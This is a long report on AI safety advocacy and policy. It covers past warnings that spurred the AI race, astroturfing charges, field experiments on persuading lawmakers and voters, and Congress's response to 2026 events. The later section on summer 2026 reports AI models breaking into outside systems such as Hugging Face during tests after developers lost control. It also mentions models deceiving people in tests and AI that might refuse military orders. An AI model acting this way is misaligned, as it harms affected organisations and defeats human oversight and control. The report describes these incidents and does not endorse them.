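Some people who warned the public about AI later helped found companies that build it. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence, and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December they and several others founded OpenAI, partly so that Google would not have the technology to itself. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more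 emphasis on safety founded another competitor, Anthropic, with early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's largest donors.

The usual reply to Ngo, that the next warning should come with a concrete request, doesn't fully answer him. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and by July he had announced xAI. He had backed a specific measure and still joined the race, because nobody could make the other companies stop.

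A better reply is that the effect of a warning depends on its audience. The people who took the warnings of 2014 most seriously included founders and investors, who could start a company but not pass a law. Voters and members of parliament can change the law but are rarely in a position to start an AI company. A prohibition like the one in the 2025 statement would also bind every company in the country that adopted it. Some of the race would probably have happened without the warnings, since Google had bought DeepMind in early 2014 and AI was already becoming profitable.

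Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made a related argument in his interview with Democracy Now!, saying that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each competitor's fear of losing to another. A general who thinks superintelligence would win wars, and that engineers can control it, has every reason to want it first, but would have much less reason if they thought nobody could control it. Advocates who dwell on how powerful AI will become may therefore be helping to persuade generals to seek it, and some viewers complained that the *AI 2027* video framed events as a contest between the United States and China. Even a general who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled might support a race if convinced that the other country will go ahead regardless, so Harris's argument works only if both sides share the fear.

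### Mass movements and the charge of astroturfing

Some advocates want to turn public concern into a movement like the one on climate change. The researcher Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that this would be a mistake. He expected crude slogans to take over the movement, which would then press for unworkable policies. He also thought serious organisations would suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people who understand the problem poorly. He gave the example of the argument over how much water data centres use.

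Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks specialists underestimate what the public can understand. She also thinks a radical wing can help moderates. Most people disliked Insulate Britain's protests, which blocked major roads, but based on its research, her organisation credits the group with making home insulation a national issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Violence, however, can discredit the whole movement. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over an alleged threat by an activist, the protest groups Stop AI and PauseAI quickly condemned violence.

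Public campaigns can also take a long time to change the law. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly. But Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, twenty years after the campaign's main committee was founded.

Critics suspect well-funded movements of astroturfing, which means disguising a campaign by wealthy interests as one by ordinary people. The accusation has been strongest against Humans First, whose history appears in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz financed. In March 2026 it brought together dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall, including an associate of Steve Bannon and an organiser from the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A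 month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. In May it published a letter, signed by Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters, asking President Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a conservative newsletter, said donors had repackaged an old regulatory programme to sell it to the right. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, estimated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years and said they had hired Republican lobbyists as cover. That total includes left-of-centre causes and general grantmaking, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI.

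Kremer answered that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she arrived, and that she had never taken his money. She said reports of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her to the subject, and that the left and right work too differently for the original alliance to succeed. Her motives may well be sincere, and Trump supporters who sign a letter are still real supporters even though a liberal donor paid for an earlier version of the group. But the complaint is mostly about where the group came from, and her answer is about the present. She told the Washington Examiner that she was raising money, and publishing her donors' names would do more to settle the matter than her denial.

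## What experiments show about persuading lawmakers and the public

Humans First can count the people who signed its letter, and ControlAI can count its briefings, but neither can tell how many people would have taken the same position anyway. An experiment can estimate that number. Researchers randomly choose who gets a briefing, a letter or a visit, and later compare them with people who got none. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in nearly everything except the contact, so a difference between them is probably due to the contact.

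Chance can make one group slightly more sympathetic, so some uncertainty always remains. Researchers often express this uncertainty as a 95 percent range, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 experiments. If the range includes zero, the contact may have had no effect. The lobbying and canvassing experiments described here concern subjects such as taxes and immigration, so their results apply to AI only by analogy.

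### Getting a meeting

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016) turned its meeting requests into an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. The group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails called these members "active political donors" when writing to 64 randomly chosen offices and "concerned constituents" when writing to the other 127.

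The label hardly affected whether an office agreed to a meeting. About 48 percent of offices agreed to meet donors and 43 percent agreed to meet constituents, a gap that would appear by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). But donors met more senior people. They saw a member of Congress or a chief of staff in 12.5 percent of offices (eight of 64), against 2.4 percent (three of 127) for constituents (p = 0.006). Donors almost certainly had an advantage, but its size is uncertain because so few of these meetings took place.

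This is somewhat encouraging for advocates without money, because one or two emails got them a meeting at more than two-fifths of the offices. But most of those meetings were with junior staff, and the AI industry has far more donors than its critics. The experiment also can't show whether meeting senior people changed anything. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, and several of their offices never answered the emails.

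### What lawmakers do with information

A meeting with an aide may still affect what goes into a bill. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a programme that pairs congressional offices with researchers. The trial, on child and family policy, began in 2019 with 96 offices and 226 researchers. In offices chosen at random, a trained intermediary asked staff what they were working on and then brought in a team of researchers who knew the subject. The other offices got only publicly available research materials.

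Over the next six months, offices in the programme were more likely to introduce bills on children and families that referred to research. The paper reports a difference of 23.3 percent, but doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points and gives no margin of error. Staff in the programme also rated research 7 percent more useful for understanding issues (p = 0.04), but no more useful as a direct basis for policy (p = 0.77).

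A bill counted if its text cited a study or called for one, so the result doesn't show that the bills were better or that any passed. The method resembles Segerie's "useful assistant", because the researchers started from what each office wanted and did not lobby. The trial gives some support to that way of getting expert knowledge into legislation, but it doesn't show what happens when an adviser makes a demand the office didn't ask for.

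*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) went further and measured whether governments adopted a policy. The heads of 1,818 small and medium-sized municipalities attended a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors in Brazil. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came.

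Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached someone in 81 percent of them. Where the mayor had not been invited, 31.7 percent of those interviewed said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error of 5.3 points implies a range from about zero to 21, so the effect could be large or negligible.

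Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on new ideas than those who did not. To allow for this, the researchers compared all invited mayors with those not invited, and attributed the whole difference to the mayors who attended. The effect across all invited mayors was therefore only about four percentage points, meaning that inviting 100 mayors would lead about four more municipalities to send reminders.

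This is still a good result for a short talk, but reminder letters are cheap and simple and bring in money, and no industry lobbies against them. A bill requiring outside audits of AI models has none of these advantages. Some mayors may also have acted because they had heard of a new idea, whatever the evidence for it. In a companion experiment with 764 municipal officials, participants on average revised their estimates of the effects of early childhood programmes after seeing a study's results, but about a quarter didn't change theirs.

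### When the information comes from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. None of the lobbyists detectably changed legislators' public positions.

The experiment most like a ControlAI briefing took place in a southern state. A disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed members face to face about bills to help veterans. The study covered 81 members and 16 bills, and each member he briefed heard about four of the bills, chosen at random. A legislative staffer gave other members the same kind of briefing. The researchers then checked which members had cosponsored each bill. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent information about education funding to nearly all the members of a northern legislature, and the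 researchers counted how many tweeted their support. The ranges in the table are based on the published standard errors.

| Who gave the information | Legislators in the study | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5 to 3) |
| Legislative staffer, in person | The same 81 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (−2 to 10) |
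| College lobbyist, by email, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4 to 1) |
| College lobbyist, by email and post, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4 to 2) |
| College association president, by email, 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The veteran's result shows why a campaign's own count of supporters can mislead. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, and those 24 cosponsored in 13 of 96 possible cases. Without a comparison group, he could honestly have reported 13 successes, but legislators whom nobody had briefed cosponsored slightly more often. ControlAI's figure is much higher, with nearly half of newly met lawmakers signing, and its subject was less familiar, but it has no comparison group.

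Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. That would be a reason to place specialists inside government, but the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than it first looks. The staffer's ten-point lead came partly from chance, because random assignment gave him more than his share of two popular bills. When Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, his effect was four points, with a range that includes zero. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about five points, so he probably did have some influence.

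The college lobbyists' failures are weaker evidence than the veteran's. In 2016 and 2017, both groups received an email asking for a tweet, and only the treatment group also received a page of research, so those experiments tested only the effect of the research. Hardly anyone in either group tweeted. Segerie thinks policymakers need to hear a message several times, and these results can't settle whether that is true. Legislators supported the college's request in one of the 85 cases where they had received the research in both years, and in two of the 85 where they had never received it.

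All four experiments also began after the bills or budget items existed, when lobbyists can change votes but have less chance to change the text. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more during drafting, which their experiments did not test. The Center for AI Policy's best claim to influence came from that stage, when three offices accepted its edits.

They also describe two experiments by other researchers. Grose and three co-authors found that lobbyists could change legislators' positions by talking to their staff over dinner, but not in the capitol, so ControlAI's adviser may have been right to regret turning down that coffee. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made no difference to legislators' support for a bill, while calls from constituents may have helped. This suggests that constituents' emails about AI may have more value than the few signatures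 they produced, though legislators may give emails less weight than phone calls because they take less effort.

ControlAI could measure its own effect by choosing at random which MPs to invite to its briefings. Suppose it invited 200 of 400 MPs it had never contacted. If 15 percent of the invited MPs later signed, against 5 percent of the others, the estimated effect would be ten percentage points, with a range of roughly four to 16, which would be precise enough to be useful. The main difficulty is that ControlAI expects supporters to persuade their colleagues. If they did, some uninvited MPs would sign because of the briefings, and the experiment would underestimate the campaign's effect.

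### Conversations on the doorstep

Segerie's doubts about single meetings draw partly on research into deep canvassing, where canvassers hold long doorstep conversations, listen without judging, and both people talk about their own experiences. He cites a change of about 0.08 standard deviations, which appears in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so 0.08 is a small shift.

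Their main experiment took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections and concerned immigrants without legal status. The researchers randomly divided 7,870 voters into three groups. Canvassers had long conversations about immigration with voters in the first group, including personal stories. With the second group, they made the same arguments without the stories. They talked to voters in the third group for about a minute on an unrelated subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, whom the researchers then invited to take surveys that did not mention the visits. The researchers also tested conversations about transgender people, at the door and by phone.

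| Conversation | Subject | Average length | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and personal stories | Immigration | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
| Arguments without stories | Immigration | 5 minutes | 0.02 (p = 0.27) |
| Arguments, personal stories and a video | Transgender people | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| Arguments and a video | Transgender people | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
| Arguments and personal stories by phone | Transgender people | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

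Chance alone would produce effects this large less than once in a thousand experiments, except for the effect of the conversation without stories. The long conversation's effect on views about immigration policy alone was 0.09, with a range of about 0.04 to 0.14. The researchers still detected this effect in a survey about four and a half months later, after an election campaign full of anti-immigration messages.

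These effects cover everyone who came to the door and gave their name, including people who ended the conversation early. Among those who stayed long enough to give their opinion of the policy, the long conversation had an effect of 0.12.

The result for arguments alone should worry people who warn about AI, because most of them rely on arguments. But Americans had heard the arguments about immigration many times, and arguments may be more persuasive when they are new. Many voters have never heard why an AI system might resist being shut down. The conversation without stories was also shorter, which might partly explain the result, although the experiment on transgender people found no evidence that longer conversations worked better.

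#### How many people a thousand conversations move

An average shift of 0.08 could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot. The immigration experiment gives a more direct measure. After the long conversation, the share of people who supported an average policy for immigrants was 2.2 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. That is about 22 more supporters for every 1,000 people who came to the door, though the p-value of 0.058 implies a range from about zero to 45.

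This assumes that people who answered the later surveys were typical of those who came to the door, and that the effect would be the same on another topic. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If opinions follow a bell curve and half the public supports a policy, shifting the curve by 0.08 standard deviations moves about 32 people in a thousand from opposition to support.

A thousand 11-minute conversations take 183 hours, or about eight hours of talking for each new supporter. Walking between houses and knocking on unanswered doors would add considerably to that. ControlAI's advisers spend roughly 55 to 70 hours on each lawmaker's signature, and the same time spent talking to voters would gain seven or eight supporters. For most campaigns, an MP who would not have signed anyway is probably worth more than eight voters spread across a country.

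Canvassers seem to have been better at strengthening support than at creating it. The share of immigration policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent (p < 0.01), or 40 more strong supporters per thousand people for an average policy. The authors did not plan either calculation in advance, so these numbers are less reliable than the main result. The increase could still matter because strong supporters are more likely to let an issue decide their vote.

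### Ordinary campaigning

Most campaigns use leaflets, short calls and advertisements rather than spending 11 minutes on each voter. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own to estimate how much this contact changes people's choice of candidate. Their best estimate for general elections is zero. They are more confident about mail, calls and visits than about television and online advertising, for which they had fewer experiments.

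"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" found larger effects when a campaign contacted voters months before a general election and their opinions were measured immediately. Those effects faded before election day, and the same contact usually stopped working as the election approached. The paper suggests that by then voters have already heard the arguments they care about and can rely on a party label to choose between candidates.

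Careful targeting sometimes helped. Working America, the canvassing organisation in the nine new experiments, ran early tests to find which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and intuition. Few AI safety groups are large enough to run similar tests.

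Campaign contact can also change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party. Leading the Future spent its $8 million against Alex Bores in a primary, so its advertisements had a better chance of working than they would have in November. Supporters of AI safety might also persuade more voters in a primary or referendum than in a general election.

### Messages about AI

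Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that they distract people from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments from February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none, and then rated what AI might do.

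The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, and both increases were statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The average rating on a ten-point scale in June rose by 0.31, but this increase was not significant after adjustment (adjusted p = 0.25).

There was little sign that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. The strongest evidence of distraction came in May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger June experiment instead found a rise of 0.11, with a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so the warnings are unlikely to have lowered that rating by much more than a fifth of a point. In February, the warnings made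 people slightly more worried about present harms.

The participants answered straight after reading, so the experiments don't show how long the effects last. Concern is easier to shift than behaviour. Some of the experiments also measured support for regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but the article's main results cover only beliefs about what AI might do.

Governments may be distracted even if individuals are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. A person can worry about both chatbots and extinction, but a ministry with five AI specialists has to divide their time between the two.

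#### Starting from what people already care about

Different advice comes from the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, in which the public ranked extinction last among AI's possible harms. The advice is to reach people through issues they already care about. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had similar priorities. They thought existential risks were less likely than present harms, but about as serious if they happened.

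A survey like Seismic's can show what parents or office workers worry about, but not whether talking about those worries will win support for a law on superintelligence, because Seismic did not randomly assign people different messages and compare the results.

Researchers could test this by showing one group of parents a message that begins with chatbots and moves on to loss of control, a second group a message about extinction alone, and a third group nothing about AI. A month later, they could ask all three groups whether they support limits on superintelligence and whether the issue would affect their vote. If the first message drew more attention but no more support for those limits, it would be useful for a child safety campaign but would do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

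#### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a longer message, but without a comparison group. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he had written with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked its own questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

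These 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 percent beforehand to 56.9 percent afterwards. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

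Chance is very unlikely to explain the overall rise, according to the paper's calculations, but there are other possible explanations. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think is expected, and those who disliked the talk may have left without filling in the second survey. Soares also gave the talk and was one of the paper's two authors. The audience was already unusually worried, since 93 percent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A similar talk might persuade people who had not chosen to come more, because more of them would be new to the subject, or less, because they would be less willing to listen.

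### Whether new opinions on AI would last

Persuasion should be easier on AI than on immigration. Few voters have long-held views on superintelligence, and neither American party has a settled position that its supporters can adopt. The newcomers at Harvard changed their views more than the experts did, which is consistent with people with weaker views being easier to persuade, though the comparison involves only a few people.

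Opinions that people form easily may not last. The early election campaigns that Kalla and Broockman studied were persuasive when voters were hearing little from the other side, but the effects disappeared once the contest was under way. If Congress comes close to passing a strict AI law, companies will spend heavily on messages about jobs and competition with China, and the parties may take opposing sides. By then, an advocate who persuaded voters a year earlier might have lost most of that support.

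Deep canvassing shows that persuasion does not always fade. In the experiment on attitudes toward transgender people, the researchers showed participants an opposing advertisement partway through the later surveys, and the effects persisted. But those conversations relied on experiences that people could recall or watch, such as a time when others had judged them for being different. Hardly any voters have a personal story about losing control of an AI system. More of them could talk about a job or a child's use of a chatbot, but this again raises the problem of turning that concern into support for a law about something else.

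Even lasting support may not affect an election. If 1,000 conversations about AI produced 22 supporters, and one in ten of them let the issue decide their vote, the campaign would gain about two votes. That rate can matter in a very close primary, but not in most elections.

The experiments provide even less evidence about whether persuasion changes laws. Lawmakers in these studies granted meetings, cosponsored bills and cited research, all of which required little of them. Only Hjort and colleagues followed persuasion through to a government's decision, and that decision was about reminder letters, a policy nobody was campaigning against.

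## The events of summer and autumn 2026 as a test of preparation

The persuasion experiments took place when no event was forcing lawmakers to think about the subject. In July 2026 AI companies began to disclose that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and in September a researcher's resignation prompted members of Congress to talk about human extinction. Advocates had prepared for such a moment by drafting laws, building contacts and warning the public. By early December dozens of members had called for action, but Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced AI.

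### From the break-ins to the elections

OpenAI admitted in July that it lost control of AI models during a cybersecurity test and that they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic disclosed that its models also broke into outside systems during such tests, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war*. Both incidents fit the definition of a warning shot because the damage was limited but the developers had lost control.

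On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the federal government order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Eight days later the consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

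On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it starts to escape human control. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some of his researchers had helped to shape the letter. In the same two weeks the heads of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta published their own plans for AI policy, so lawmakers looking for a ready proposal could choose from several written by the industry.

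On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Five days later Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a job at OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he gave up his shares in the company. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.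 Some readers took this for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from going public.

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. However, the House planned to meet on only four more days before the 3 November elections, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, used some of that time for a bill on data centres. Many Democrats described AI as a task for 2027. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

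The Senate came closer to acting. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By 16 September the window for acting before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled. Another group of senators proposed a narrower measure that would set disclosure rules for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

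If Coxon's post opened a policy window, it stayed open for about eight days. A group that began drafting on the day of the post would have needed to write a bill, find a sponsor and win over the Senate leadership in that time.

### Where matters stood in December

Democrats won a majority that begins in January, and members of Congress were already discussing what to do about AI in the new session. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills waiting in committee on subjects from copyright to kill switches. Senator Sanders declared a national emergency over AI, but a senator's declaration has no legal force.

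In early December, Transformer compared the three main proposals on frontier AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where the Center for AI Policy had also decided to put its proposed office. They differ in strictness. The revised Frontier Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

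The industry's position has also moved. The Chamber of Progress, the trade group whose head had mocked Alex Bores's supporters after his defeat, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI. Like the earlier polls, it measures whether people agree, not how much the issue matters to them.

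President Trump is still the main obstacle. Any bill needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and in September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### What advocates and lawmakers had ready

Lawmakers who already had a bill could respond to Coxon's post at once. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in 2025 to create a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems, so they only had to write to their leaders and ask for a vote, citing the summer's break-ins. Lieu promoted his kill switch bill, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted the Frontier Act. Solender wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the warnings had "breathed new life" into such proposals.

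| Proposal | Who put it forward | What it asks for | What was ready by 8 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI | Full bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Power to shut down dangerous AI systems | Full bill |
| Frontier Act | Trahan and Obernolte | Comprehensive federal rules | An existing proposal, later revised |
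| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban and a temporary pause | An announcement; the bill followed on 23 September |
| Bipartisan Senate bill | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks | Terms under negotiation |
| Coalition letter of 16 September | 20 organisations and five individuals | Minimum conditions for any federal law | Demands that several signatories had made before |

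#### The superintelligence ban

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

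It is not publicly clear who drafted the bill or when they started, but several of its parts appeared in earlier proposals. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill also had a new federal agency, approval before release and long prison terms, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The resemblance doesn't prove that Sen. Bernie Sanders's staff used either text, because governments already approve medicines before sale and imprison people who make nuclear weapons. The bill does have one explicit source, which is promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, quotes these promises and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

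The clause on precursors would need more work before a court could apply it. Researchers have caught current commercial models deceiving people in tests, so the clause, read literally, might ban products that millions of people use.

Sanders had met advocates well before the crisis. Jeffrey Ladish founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, but came to think that there was plenty of research on the danger and too few people to explain it. By April 2026 he had appeared with Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Sanders announced the ban more than four months later. He already had his own reasons to distrust AI companies, however. In an op-ed on his office's website, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asks how people will feed their families if machines take their jobs, and whether AI will give more power to the "Oligarchs"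 who control it.

The ban divided the advocates. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

#### The Senate negotiations

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated the bipartisan bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described its terms, based on conversations with Senate aides and a lobbyist involved in the talks. AI developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce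 their own laws on some of the same risks.

The senators must have started work on their bill before Coxon's post, since they were talking about introducing it only two days later. They were also combining familiar ideas. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care, and opponents of state AI laws had been trying to override them since 2025.

The companies were also pressing for a law. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements before Congress adjourned. He wanted them to apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems. Four months earlier he had boasted about OpenAI's success in shaping state laws through governors, so advocates had reason to read closely any text he supported.

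#### The coalition letter

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the letter the coalition sent to Senate leaders on 16 September. The signatories asked that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine advanced models before companies deploy them, even internally, and that Congress let states go further. The last request responded to the terms Rozen had reported five days earlier.

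The letter's drafters are not named, but its signatories show how it could come together so quickly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had all sponsored California's bills, signed it, as did the national sister organisation of the fourth sponsor. Alex Bores, Daniel Kokotajlo and MIRI's Malo Bourgon signed as individuals. These people had already argued over audits, internal use and binding standards in two state legislatures, and had lost on several of those issues, so they could restate their positions in days. They had also gained partners with other concerns, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies.

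But the letter sets conditions for a bill that other people were writing and includes no draft text of its own. The coalition had agreed on what a law must contain but not on a specific law, and the letter came out on the day Everett and Gold reported that time was running out.

### How many members of Congress were already paying attention

Advocates had found Congress a difficult audience for years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute tried to bring up superintelligence at a 2023 forum, and another speaker advised against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. By 2025 some members were raising the subject themselves. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling a witness at a House hearing that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" facing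 the country.

In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* counted roughly 20 members of Congress whose public statements took human-level AI seriously, with no clear split between the parties. It used one AI model to search for every member's statements and another to score them, a quick method that can miss or misread remarks. Segerie estimates that by mid-2026 about 40 of the 535 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. The two counts use different definitions, so they don't show that the number doubled in six months.

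Nobody appears to have published a comparable count since September. Solender's figure of "dozens" of members calling for action suggests a large increase, but some of them may only have been responding to the week's news. The earlier counts are probably a better guide to which members would keep working on the subject, because a member who discussed loss of control in January did so when few voters were asking about it.

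The members' worries also varied widely. At a House roundtable in April 2026, they raised chatbots that handle government data, fake pornography, AI's energy use and AI systems that might refuse military orders, according to an article republished by Rep. Dave Min's office.

ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and over 195,000 messages from constituents urging their representatives to prohibit superintelligence. At the rate estimated for its British emails, those messages would have won over about 100 to 195 members of Congress. Far fewer members supported a ban in September, so the British rate doesn't apply to Congress. American offices get far more mail than British ones, and a member who supports a ban has to oppose a much larger industry.

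### Writing the plan before the crisis

Some advocates recommend writing a crisis plan in advance, because a crisis leaves little time to think. The planner chooses the one to three events most likely to make AI the country's main political issue and lists who will do what in the first hours and days after each. The plan includes current contact details for legislators' staff, officials, reporters and independent experts, and draft texts that need only a few facts filled in. The planner revises it at least twice a year, since aides change jobs and drafts go out of date.

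Much of the benefit comes from working backwards from first-day tasks to the preparation they require. A group that plans to call the Senate Commerce Committee on the first day, but realises it knows nobody there, can start arranging meetings while the committee still has time for them.

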